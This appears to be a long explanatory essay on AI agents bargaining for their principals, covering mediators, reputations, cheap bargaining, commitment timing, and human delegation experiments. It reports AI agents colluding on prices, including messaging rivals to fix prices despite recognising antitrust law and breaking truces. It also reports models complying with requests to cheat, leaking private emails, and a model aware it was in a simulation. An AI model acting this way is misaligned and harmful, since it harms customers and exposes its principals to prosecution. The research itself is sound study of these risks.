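Agents can also use a mediator, and the power it needs depends on the conflict. In the concert example, a mediator could toss a coin and tell both friends where to go. Each would follow the advice if the other did, because going elsewhere would mean sitting alone. Each friend's average payoff would be 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the equilibrium where they choose separately at random.

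In the price game, the mediator must be able to set prices for the firms that authorise it, because advice alone is not enough. Suppose it promises to set High if both firms sign up, and Low for a firm that signs up alone. If both sign up, each earns 10. A firm that withdraws faces a Low price from its rival and earns at most 5, so both will stay. The firms need to trust the mediator not to favour one of them or leak their information. Tennenholtz noted that the computer in his model could also count as a mediator, but the programs in that model do the reasoning, so the computer needs no judgement.

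### A lawyer's reputation

A principal that nobody trusts may be able to hire an agent that people trust. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, suggested that clients who distrust each other could commit to cooperating by choosing lawyers with a reputation for cooperation. By contrast, the dominant view of lawyers, as Croson and Mnookin (1997) describe it in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, is that they prolong and escalate disputes in ways that benefit the profession more than its clients.

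Suppose two people are in a legal dispute, and each can share documents promptly or obstruct the other, with the same payoffs as High and Low in the price game. Both clients would obstruct, although each would prefer that both cooperate. Now suppose each openly hires a lawyer who would lose future work worth 8 by obstructing. A client could gain only 2 by obstructing a cooperative opponent, which is too little to compensate the lawyer for that loss. If either client hires an aggressive lawyer instead, the other can do the same before the case begins, and each client will then expect a payoff of 5. Both therefore have reason to hire cooperative lawyers.

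This depends on each client seeing whom the other has hired, on future clients hearing about bad behaviour, and on those future clients wanting a cooperative lawyer. If they prefer a ruthless one, obstruction could bring in more work. A lawyer who gets on well with the other side may also pretend to be tough to reassure the client.

The New Jersey pay disputes do not test this idea, because a cooperative reputation would matter most in the cases that never reached arbitration.

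An AI model might build a reputation faster than any lawyer, because it can take part in millions of negotiations. Its developer could also lose much more from a single broken promise than one client could gain. But two agents with the same model can have different private instructions, so good behaviour by one is limited evidence about the other. An agent caught cheating could also easily return under a new name. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, propose tying reputations to verified identities, though they note that people can get round some identity checks by opening new accounts.

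### Could cheap bargaining settle more disputes?

The title of Shahidi and colleagues' chapter refers to the economist Ronald Coase. In 1937 Coase argued that firms exist partly because using a market has costs, such as those of finding prices and negotiating contracts. In 1960 he applied similar reasoning to disputes, arguing that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will make any deal that leaves both better off.

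Suppose a café's evening music is worth 60 a month to its owner but does 100 of harm to a neighbour, and the law allows the music. The neighbour could pay the owner 80 to stop, and each would gain 20. But if negotiating and enforcing the deal costs each of them 25, they won't make it and the music will continue. If AI agents could do the same work for 1 each, both people would gain 19.

Shahidi and colleagues focus mainly on markets, but they expect agents to negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance cheaply, and this deal requires all three. Agents can also run many negotiations at once and start them long in advance. In January 2026, for example, an agent could have been bargaining over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027.

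By making bargaining easier, agents could also make it practical to use better systems for matching people. The deferred acceptance algorithm, for example, can match workers with employers. Participants rank their options, and the algorithm finds a stable result, in which no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Few people want to rank hundreds of jobs, but an agent could do it for them. The rankings would have to be accurate, however, and the agents in Anthropic's book market often misjudged their owners' tastes.

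A deal can fail even when costs are low. Suppose the café's music instead does 1 of harm to each of 100 neighbours. Each would be better off paying 0.80 to stop it, but would prefer to let the other 99 pay. Their agents would face the same social dilemma even if they worked for nothing. A contract that required all 100 signatures would prevent free-riding, but it would also let any neighbour hold out for a discount.

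Agents may also have less reason to settle quickly. Shahidi and colleagues note that classic theories of bargaining assume that the parties are impatient. An agent that can haggle for months with little effort can wait for the other side to give in. Because agents take so little effort to use, they may pursue weak complaints that people would not have thought worth pursuing themselves, just as restaurant assistants make needless bookings. Shahidi and colleagues already see a similar problem in hiring, where AI-written applications can swamp employers. They consider the overall effect on welfare an open question.

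*Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild's published response to the chapter, focuses on who controls the channels between agents. Large platforms could keep outside agents from communicating freely, making it hard for customers to leave. The platforms would then keep much of the gain from easier bargaining. Rothschild also warns that a company's own chatbot serves the company, even if it claims to represent the customer. But he is hopeful about agents that customers control, and argues that critics should compare them with fallible people rather than with a perfect negotiator.

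### Proof, secrecy and timing

Publishing an agent's program, like publishing its prompt, does not prove that the firm will run it. A shared computer could solve part of this problem by running both sides' code, but Tennenholtz points out that the computer need not have the authority to carry out the choices. Firm A's program might output High while the firm's manager quietly offers customers a discount.

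Language models are also hard to check, because nobody can yet read a model's intentions from its internal numbers as a programmer reads a short rule. Even the agent's own user may be unable to check it. LaMontagne describes a customer who is happy with the price an agent negotiated but cannot tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent favoured a sponsor. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents avoided part of this problem by writing ordinary code that others could inspect. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) proposes using promises that the parties can check afterwards. For example, parties can more easily observe whether a country has disarmed than whether its delegate has adopted a new way of scoring outcomes.

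Openness can also cost a principal money, since a seller who can read the bicycle buyer's program will learn the buyer's limit. The two sides could instead send their limits to a neutral program that announces only the halfway price. This keeps the limits secret but does not stop either side from lying about them. If the seller's true limit is $40 and the buyer's is $70, honest reports would give a price of $55, but a buyer who claims a limit of $50 would pay only $45. A seller can exaggerate in the same way. If the buyer claims $50 and the seller claims $60, the program will report that no deal is possible, and they will lose a trade worth $30 to them in total.

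Agents can also commit too soon. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that if commitments take time to verify, two AI systems may lock in incompatible demands before either learns what the other has done. Each may rush because it hopes to commit first, and a hasty commitment may not allow for a safe improvement later.

Waiting has its own risks, because some safe improvements may work only if agents adopt them before making other commitments. One example is a surrogate goal, a harmless target that an agent treats as slightly more important than what its principal values. A firm's agent might care slightly more about a worthless file than about the customer database, so that a blackmailer would threaten the file instead. The agent should concede no more than before, and if the blackmailer carries out the threat, the firm loses nothing of value. But if the agent decides how firmly to resist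 threats before it adopts the surrogate goal, a rival may suspect that it chose a tough policy because it expected to have nothing at stake.

Ordinary safety rules could accidentally rule out this option. A developer might reasonably forbid an AI system from changing its goals without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that if a war had left nobody to give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach anyone. The exception would need careful limits, since a system could misuse it by claiming that a harmful change was a surrogate goal.

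The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without special encouragement, but it is not confident enough to rely on this. Its informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the idea, even with a lot of background material. It plans to develop proper tests.

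## Do the pricing agents of rival firms compete or collude?

Pricing seems to be the clearest exception to the claim that agents inherit their principals' conflicts. In many experiments, agents that each serve one firm have settled on high prices that also benefit the rival. They met repeatedly, so each could answer a price cut with one of its own, and they did this without signing a contract or reading each other's code.

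### When a price cut stops paying

Suppose the two agents play the price game every month, with no known last month. Let δ be the value of next month's profit relative to this month's, so δ is 0.9 for an owner who values 10 next month the same as 9 now. A low δ may reflect impatience or a high chance that the market will disappear. Both agents use the retaliating strategy from the 100-month game, which economists call a grim trigger. Once its rival picks Low, an agent picks Low in every later month.

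An agent that undercuts gains 2 in the first month (12 instead of 10) and loses 5 in every later month (5 instead of 10). The later losses are worth 5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ and so on, which adds up to 5δ/(1 − δ). Undercutting therefore does not pay if

5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/7.

Both prices can stay High if next month is worth at least 2/7 of this month, or about 29%. The punishment can also be temporary. If both agents returned to High after a single month at Low, the undercutter would lose 5δ, which is enough to deter it if δ is at least 0.4.

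Speed matters because an undercutter profits only until its rival responds. If the rival takes three months to notice and react, the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 2/7, so δ must be at least 0.66. Software that checks and resets prices every day makes the condition easier to meet. An owner who valued next month's profit at 1% of this month's would still value tomorrow's at about 86% of today's, far above the required 2/7 (about 29%).

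*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) argues that software also removes human weaknesses that make cartels fragile, such as poor memory and anger. This argument is theoretical, and neither it nor the threshold establishes that agents would use their advantages to keep prices high. The threshold shows that High prices can last, but two agents that always pick Low are also in equilibrium, whatever δ is. Only experiments can show which outcome a particular program reaches.

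### Programs that learned to keep prices high

In an influential 2020 demonstration, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had sellers set prices using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices and gradually learns which ones lead to the highest long-term profit. The programs learned to charge more than the one-round equilibrium price and to punish price cuts with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them.

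Language models need no such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in the same simulated market, where two firms sell slightly different products that each cost 1 to make. Under the demand formula, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47 if the firms competed for only one round, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

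Fish and colleagues used a copy of GPT-4 as each firm's pricing agent and instructed it to maximise long-run profit. Each agent could see its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. The researchers did not tell it the demand formula or that its rival was a program, and the agents could not exchange messages. They ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each of two prompts.

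Both prompts led to prices above the one-round equilibrium. One mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The other instead repeated that profit was the goal and led to much higher prices, with combined profits close to a monopolist's. Neither prompt told the agents to avoid price wars or to cooperate.

Prices can stay high without a threat of retaliation if agents fail to discover that undercutting is profitable. Fortune describes a study of simulated financial trading in which some bots gave up a strategy for good after one bad result. They traded cautiously even when bolder trades would have earned more, and their shared caution benefited them all. The study called this "artificial stupidity". An owner could profit by replacing such a bot with a better one, so this restraint may not last.

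Fish and colleagues tested whether expected retaliation affected the language models' prices. They returned to earlier points in completed runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it otherwise would have. It set a lower price when the inserted sentences were about undercutting. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, much as the Q-learning programs did. Concern about price wars therefore explains at least part of the result.

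Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up products, and *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents did this in simulated markets. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, ran a small test with two agents based on Google's Gemini. When prompted to produce efficiently, each agent dominated one of two products after two rounds. When prompted to dominate the market and undercut their competitor, the agents took five rounds to divide the products even partially. The test ran for only ten rounds per prompt, so the evidence is weak, but it again suggests that harmless-looking instructions can reduce competition.

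### Sellers that can write to each other

Real agents may have email, which makes it easier for them to agree on a price. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes markets with three to eight sellers, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

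Without communicating directly, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too. But sellers with the same costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition, and Anthropic does not report how far above cost the prices were, so the explicit agreements are stronger evidence of collusion.

Andon Labs, a research group, tests models in a simulated vending-machine business. In February 2026, it reported a competitive version in which Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each ran a machine at the same location. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, each model's task was to maximise its bank balance after a simulated year.

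In a message quoted by Inc., Opus 4.6 proposed to a rival that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and said that another seller was already coordinating with it. Futurism reported that the price of water rose to $3 and that the model remarked, "My pricing coordination worked!" TechRadar also reports that the model indicated it knew it was in a simulation, so it might act differently in a real shop.

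Newer models have not consistently become more or less likely to collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other simulated businesses, the later Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages to other agents and, relative to the number of messages, wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

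The agreements did not always last. In another Andon Labs simulation, three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). If three sellers charge $2.15 and split the customers equally, each earns about 22 cents for every bottle the three sell. A seller that attracts every customer by charging $2.14 earns 64 cents per bottle.

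TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. A message proposing a price makes it easier for agents to coordinate, but they still have an incentive to cheat.

### Would high prices survive in a real market?

Experiments often use identical sellers, but real firms differ in their software, data and goals. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied these features using agents based mainly on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The prompt made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

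| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted language model | 10% |
| Two language models, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
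| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

The repeated price game helps explain the first three rows. Both firms must be patient enough, because if Firm B's δ is only 0.2, its agent will undercut and Firm A will have no reason to stay at High. Limited data weakens the threat of retaliation. If an agent has a chance ρ of detecting its rival's undercutting each month, the rival's δ must be at least 2/(2 + 5ρ). This minimum is the original 2/7 when detection is certain, but 0.8 when the chance is 10%.

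More sellers also make cheating more tempting. Each of n sellers in a cartel earns 1/n of the profit, but if the cheapest seller gets every customer, one that cheats can take almost all of the profit for a round. If competition then eliminates everyone's profit, the discount factor δ must be at least 1 − 1/n to prevent cheating. That threshold is 1/2 for two sellers and 4/5 for five. The rising threshold fits the fall in prices with four and five sellers, but not the rise with three.

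Keppo and colleagues found that pairing models of different sizes did not restore competition. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Different models may therefore be a weaker safeguard than fundamentally different kinds of software.

Using different software may not be enough to prevent high prices. Fish and colleagues report that prices stayed high when firms used different pricing algorithms, and when demand was noisy or unequal. They also found high prices with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4.

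Noise would quickly end cooperation between agents that never forgive. With a 5% chance each month that one of them mistook weak sales for a rival's price cut, high prices would last only about 20 months on average. Agents whose punishments fade can recover from such mistakes, which may help explain why noise did not bring prices down in this experiment.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first tested seven ordinary learning programs in every pairing. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. But programs that learned only from their own results needed at least 100,000 rounds to get there, which would take more than 11 years for a shop that changed its price every hour.

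When language models played copies of themselves, the results depended on how the researchers set them up. Models that chose one price each round after seeing their rivals' past prices kept prices high. Prices fell towards the competitive level among models that saw a summary of past results and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 rounds.

Mixing different setups sometimes produced a third pattern, in which one agent kept its price high and the other learned to sell just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some customers. Both agents' prices could stay above cost, so customers could still pay more than under full competition. An average price would not show the repeated cuts.

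High prices could also attract a new competitor that undermines a cartel by charging less, though the newcomer might instead use a similar agent and keep its own price high. Fish and colleagues' main experiment did not test this, because it had the same two sellers throughout.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. As Keppo and colleagues note, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted it. If the software had simply predicted demand better, a lone adopter would probably have gained too. The pattern fits the idea that stations can sustain high prices once they can all respond quickly to a rival's cut. But the study covered earlier pricing software, so it doesn't show how often language models would have the same effect.

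### Whose conflict did the agents resolve?

Rival sellers compete for customers, but they share an interest in making those customers pay more. An agent that faithfully represents a seller takes on both interests. When the agents set prices repeatedly, they can act on the shared interest, just as the owners could if they set prices themselves. The three agents that sabotaged one another over a single codebase had no comparable way to all gain by making an outsider worse off.

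Customers pay for this cooperation, so it does not mean that delegation has made the principals more generous. According to the demand formula in Fish and colleagues' market, moving from the one-round equilibrium to the monopoly price would raise the two firms' combined profit by about 23 per round and cost customers about 39. Sales would fall from about 94 units to 73, so some people who would have paid more than the product cost to make would go without it.

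An agent that emails rivals to fix prices creates a control problem if its owner wants only lawful profits, because it exposes the firm to prosecution. In Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed minimum prices and a division of products anyway, TechRepublic reports.

An owner may also be unaware of the problem. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. Yet in the researchers' own experiment, agents built on GPT-4 had kept prices high. Clear instructions may help. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. But an owner who knows that the agent's restraint towards rivals is profitable may prefer not to give such instructions.

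### When buyers have agents too

Buyers' agents could make cartels harder to sustain by finding the cheapest seller and switching to it immediately. Suppose this raised the earnings of the only firm charging Low from 12 to 18. A firm that undercut its rival would then gain 8 in the first month, and δ would have to be at least 8/13, or about 0.62, to prevent undercutting.

Buyers could also combine many small purchases into a large one. If they awarded a single contract every ten months, the losing seller would have to wait ten months to retaliate. The condition for collusion would become δ¹⁰ ≥ 2/7, so the monthly δ would have to be at least 0.88. Daily repricing, by contrast, lowers the monthly δ required.

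Private negotiation could help too, because a seller can offer one buyer a discount without revealing it to rivals. But if buyers' agents published every offer they received, sellers could detect rivals' price cuts more easily. Buyers' agents could also collude with one another, which would hurt sellers.

There is little direct evidence on such markets. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round simulations in which language models acted as three buyers and three sellers. The prompts gave instructions for sending messages and the option to stay silent. Cartels still formed spontaneously, so giving both sides agents did not prevent price-fixing.

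### What competition law covers

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, even if they use software to carry out the agreement. As Jain and Kiran recount, the federal competition authorities said in March 2024 that hotel companies could not use algorithms to evade the law. The Justice Department also alleged that RealPage's software let landlords share sensitive data and align their rents.

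It is harder to prove collusion when agents keep prices high just by watching one another, because similar prices alone generally do not prove an agreement. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) adds that it may be impossible to attribute intent, in the traditional sense, to an AI system. Schwartz (2026) argues in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* that enforcing existing law does not fully address the risks.

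Firms cannot assume that this uncertainty protects them. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, warned in a speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Bichler and colleagues argue that, besides checking the model and its prompt, an auditor would need to know what market data the agent sees, how often it changes its prices and what kinds of agents it competes against.

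## How hard do people and developers let agents fight for one side?

An owner who tells a pricing agent not to collude gives up profit so that customers pay less. Other principals make a similar choice when they tell an agent how hard to bargain. A faithful agent would follow whatever they prefer, but experiments suggest that people's preferences depend on how they give the agent its instructions. People may ask an agent to be fairer, or less honest, than they would be themselves.

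### Writing the rules in advance

Programming an agent seems to make people fairer when they divide money. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four experiments that compared people who used an agent with people who dealt with someone directly. One task was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Proposers usually offer 40% to 50% of the sum, and responders usually reject offers of about 20%.

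People may make generous offers more from fear of rejection than from a sense of fairness, so the researchers also used the impunity game, in which proposers keep their own share even if the responder refuses the rest. People tend to offer less in this game, though still more than nothing.

People showed more regard for the other person when they programmed an agent than when they acted directly, but they showed less regard when an agent represented the other person. If both sides use agents, the two effects work against each other.

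De Melo and colleagues link the harsher treatment to psychological distance. Earlier research found that people are less generous to others who are anonymous or far away, and an agent adds to the distance between the two sides. People may write fairer programs because they have to decide in advance which offers to accept. This means comparing many cases at once, and a social norm such as an equal split keeps the answers consistent.

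If this is right, the planning matters more than the machine. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) note in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* that de Melo found the same result when participants only listed in advance what they would do in each situation. But in an experiment by Brandts and Charness, planning made no difference to how people played the prisoner's dilemma.

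De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, tested whether people cooperate when they act through a machine. Participants faced a social dilemma in which they could run a car's air conditioning for their own comfort or turn it off to save energy. They were more likely to turn it off when they programmed a self-driving car than when they drove, however selfish they considered themselves, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* Larger follow-up experiments gave the same result. There were 1,225 volunteers, according to a press release from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

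In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch says that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the team to think AI representatives might make people more selfish. The researchers believe the opposite happened because people who program a car think less about short-term rewards. Someone planning next week's journey, for example, does not feel the heat of being stuck at a red light.

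This makes it harder to say what a faithful delegate is. A car that leaves the air conditioning off follows its owner's plan but may go against what the owner wants at the red light. The experiments took place on computers, so participants didn't feel the heat, and a real driver might override the program.

### Paying towards a shared target

Fernández Domingos and colleagues used the climate game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models, and set the risk of catastrophe at 90%. Groups of six people either played it themselves or let simple programs play as their agents. Some participants chose one of five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters, while others set their own agent's rules. Nobody could intervene once the agents had started.

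| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Six agents that people had chosen | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Six agents that people had customised | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The two kinds of all-agent group together succeeded in 20 of 23 games. With so few groups, this is weak evidence that delegation helped. If delegation made no difference, chance would give the agents a lead at least this large about one time in six.

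Three of the ready-made agents paid a fixed amount each round (0, 2 or 4). A fourth paid only when the others had paid little in the previous round, and a fifth only when they had paid enough. Fewer participants chose the agent that never paid than the researchers' model of human play predicted. Of the 48 people who set their own rules, 31% had their agent pay 2 every round, 41% had it make up for shortfalls, and only 8% had it never pay.

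Even an owner who cared only about money could choose an agent that pays its share, so these choices need not reflect generosity. If the other five players each pay 20, a player who pays nothing leaves the fund at 100 and keeps only 4 on average, while a player who also pays 20 keeps 20.

Delegation may have helped by preventing people from changing their minds, since an agent keeps to its rules. A player who sees others hold back may become angry or fear exploitation and stop contributing, and the group then fails.

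Although the agents were steadier, individual payoffs varied more in groups with agents than in groups without them. Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, but those who had customised an agent were more willing to use one again.

### Leaving the agent to work out the cheating

In the experiments on fairness, participants chose what their agents would do. An owner can also give an agent a goal and leave the method open. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people use this option.

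Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told a machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
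| They chose a set of examples to train a machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people let participants report for themselves if they preferred. The results were almost the same among those who chose to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to vague instructions. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to state the lie explicitly. Turning a dial towards profit can also lead the agent to lie, but without the person mentioning a lie, so people can still think of themselves as honest.

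Distance from the act may make cheating easier even for people who have to describe it, so vagueness may not be the whole explanation. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. They had also expected more people to delegate when instructions could be vague, but about half delegated with every interface.

Most language models take instructions in ordinary sentences, which can be vague or precise. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. The participants classified about a quarter of these instructions as asking for some cheating, with no significant difference between the two kinds of agent.

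In a fourth experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, knowing that a 35% tax on whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%. The gap is statistically significant but small.

Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied. Human agents earned money by following instructions, yet they carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. Four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

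An employee's reluctance to cheat can thus restrain an employer, and an obedient machine removes that restraint. However, the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The tasks also had no opponent, since the cheating cost the experimenters or a charity. The results therefore show how readily people let an agent break a rule, but not how hard they would let it fight a rival.

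### Why the findings point in different directions

Deciding in advance is not enough to make people behave better. Participants who wrote a rule in advance for every number on the die cheated more than people who reported for themselves. Deciding in advance may not have improved honesty because 95% of the people who reported for themselves were already honest, which left almost no room for improvement. Another possible reason is that a false die report has no obvious victim, whereas a rule for the ultimatum game decides how much a particular person gets.

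The owner's interests matter too. In the climate game, a selfish owner can do best with an agent that pays its share. In a negotiation, every concession on price costs the owner money. The evidence on negotiation conflicts. De Melo and colleagues, whose tasks included a negotiation, found that people were fairer when they acted through an agent. But Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite three other studies of negotiation or trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are face to face.

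Research on human agents suggests that blame also matters. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could hire someone to decide how much to give away. They tended to hire whoever gave least, and recipients got less than when people decided for themselves. In an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, where the people affected could punish an unfair decision, outcomes were about as fair with delegation as without it.

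*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. The experiments suggest that the answer depends partly on the product's design. Users might give harsher instructions to a shopping app with a slider from "friendly" to "ruthless" than to one that asks what the agent should say if the seller refuses a first offer, though none of these experiments compared two such apps.

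### What developers are considering

Developers design these interfaces and train the agent's default manner, so they partly decide how hard it will fight. The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic had sought advice on this from law firms. According to NDTV Profit, two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking told the newspaper that the company had asked how lawyers represent a client in a negotiation while still honouring a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment.

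The company is reportedly working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users want incompatible things. The Insider, a Russian news site, adds that the company is studying how insistent an agent should be, how often it should consult its user, and how it can judge whether another AI system is reliable without distrusting everyone.

Frequent consultation takes up the user's time, which the agent was supposed to save. It can also weaken the user's position, because a limit is less credible if the agent can ask to change it. But too little consultation risks conflict that no principal would endorse.

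Another idea is a digitally signed document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article, likens this to a power of attorney. The document could prove to a seller that an agent may spend up to $60, but it would not settle whether the agent should accept a fair price of $55 or hold out for $45.

In their report on the book market, as described by Realtid, Anthropic's researchers also note that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. These measures would protect the agent's own user but would not define the agent's duties to the other side.

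A developer that wants its agents to treat the other side honestly may find a general principle too weak. Köbis and colleagues tried three warnings on the language models. The first reminded them that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, the second called inaccurate reporting of the die roll dishonest, and the third flatly prohibited it. The researchers placed each warning either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instructions.

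The warnings generally reduced cheating, and GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded to them most readily. The prohibition at the end of the user's instructions worked best. Developers can put one general principle in front of every conversation, but they cannot foresee every task and write a separate prohibition for each one.

Developers could also make it easy not to delegate. In the third and fourth experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest not delegating could even be the default.

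### Loyalty and its limits in law

The law has long governed people who act for others. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, sets out the American rules as summarised in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an American Law Institute reference work that courts widely treat as authoritative. Under these rules, an agent must act solely for the principal, protect the principal's confidential information, disclose facts the principal would want to know, act with care and obey lawful instructions.

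The word "lawful" limits how far an agent may go, and so does the agent's liability to outsiders. An agent who commits fraud or misrepresentation is personally liable to the person harmed, even when acting within the authority the principal gave. A lawyer selling a client's house can hold out for the highest price, but may have to pay damages for inventing a rival offer to get it.

These rules restrict deceit much more than hard bargaining. A duty to act solely for the client gives a lawyer no reason to concede money to the other side. Cheong and colleagues consider it a failure of loyalty when lawyers harm their clients by accommodating opposing counsel. An agent may serve two principals with conflicting interests only if both give informed consent.

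It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. A human agent who breaks the rules can lose money, reputation or liberty, and an AI agent has none of these to lose. The threat of liability could still influence the companies behind it, but several may have shaped what it did, since one may have trained the model, another may run it and a third may have built the application. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks who would bear the loss from a bad deal: the organisation that deployed the agent, the AI provider or the person who wrote the system prompt.

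French law raises a similar difficulty. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* explains that the Civil Code has regulated the power to act for someone else since 1804 and requires whoever holds it to stay within its terms. But the code gives this power to a person, and an AI agent is not a person. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

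Even if it were clear who was responsible for an agent's actions, its instructions would still need interpreting. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. He asks whether the instruction contains implied limits, and when the agent should return for consent. The request puts all the emphasis on profit, which gives the agent a reason to use fake reviews or false claims about a product even though the user has not asked for them.

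Some AI agents also serve their users less loyally than the law would expect of a person. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another study they describe, AI agents handed over 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone who was not their owner called the request urgent. Rules that only stopped agents from fighting too hard would not protect these users.

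### Should agents give weight to the other side?

A developer could go beyond honesty and have its agents count part of the other side's gain as their own. In the bicycle sale, asking for $65 instead of $55 raised the seller's average gain from $15 to $17.50 but cut the buyer's from $15 to $3.50, partly because some sales fell through.

Suppose the seller's agent counts each dollar of the buyer's gain as w dollars. It prefers the lower price if

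15 + 15w ≥ 17.5 + 3.5w, or w ≥ 0.22.

A modest weight is therefore enough to prevent the breakdowns. The seller gives up $2.50 on average and the buyer gains $11.50.

Most people buy as well as sell. If someone does each equally often and the seller always names the price, that person's average gain per bargain depends on everyone's agents as follows:

| | Other people's agents ask for $55 | Other people's agents ask for $65 |
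|---|---|---|
| **Your agent asks for $55** | $15 | $9.25 |
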